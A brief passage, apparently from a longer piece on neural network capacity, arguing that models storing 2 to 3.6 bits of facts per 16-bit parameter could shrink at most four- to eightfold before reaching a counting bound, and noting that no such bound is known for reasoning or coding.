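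The flat trend for facts doesn't prove a minimum, since it might only mean that nobody has found a better way to train. But networks that store 2 to 3.6 bits in a 16-bit parameter could shrink by a factor of at most four to eight before they reached the counting bound. Nobody has a comparable lower bound for reasoning or coding.
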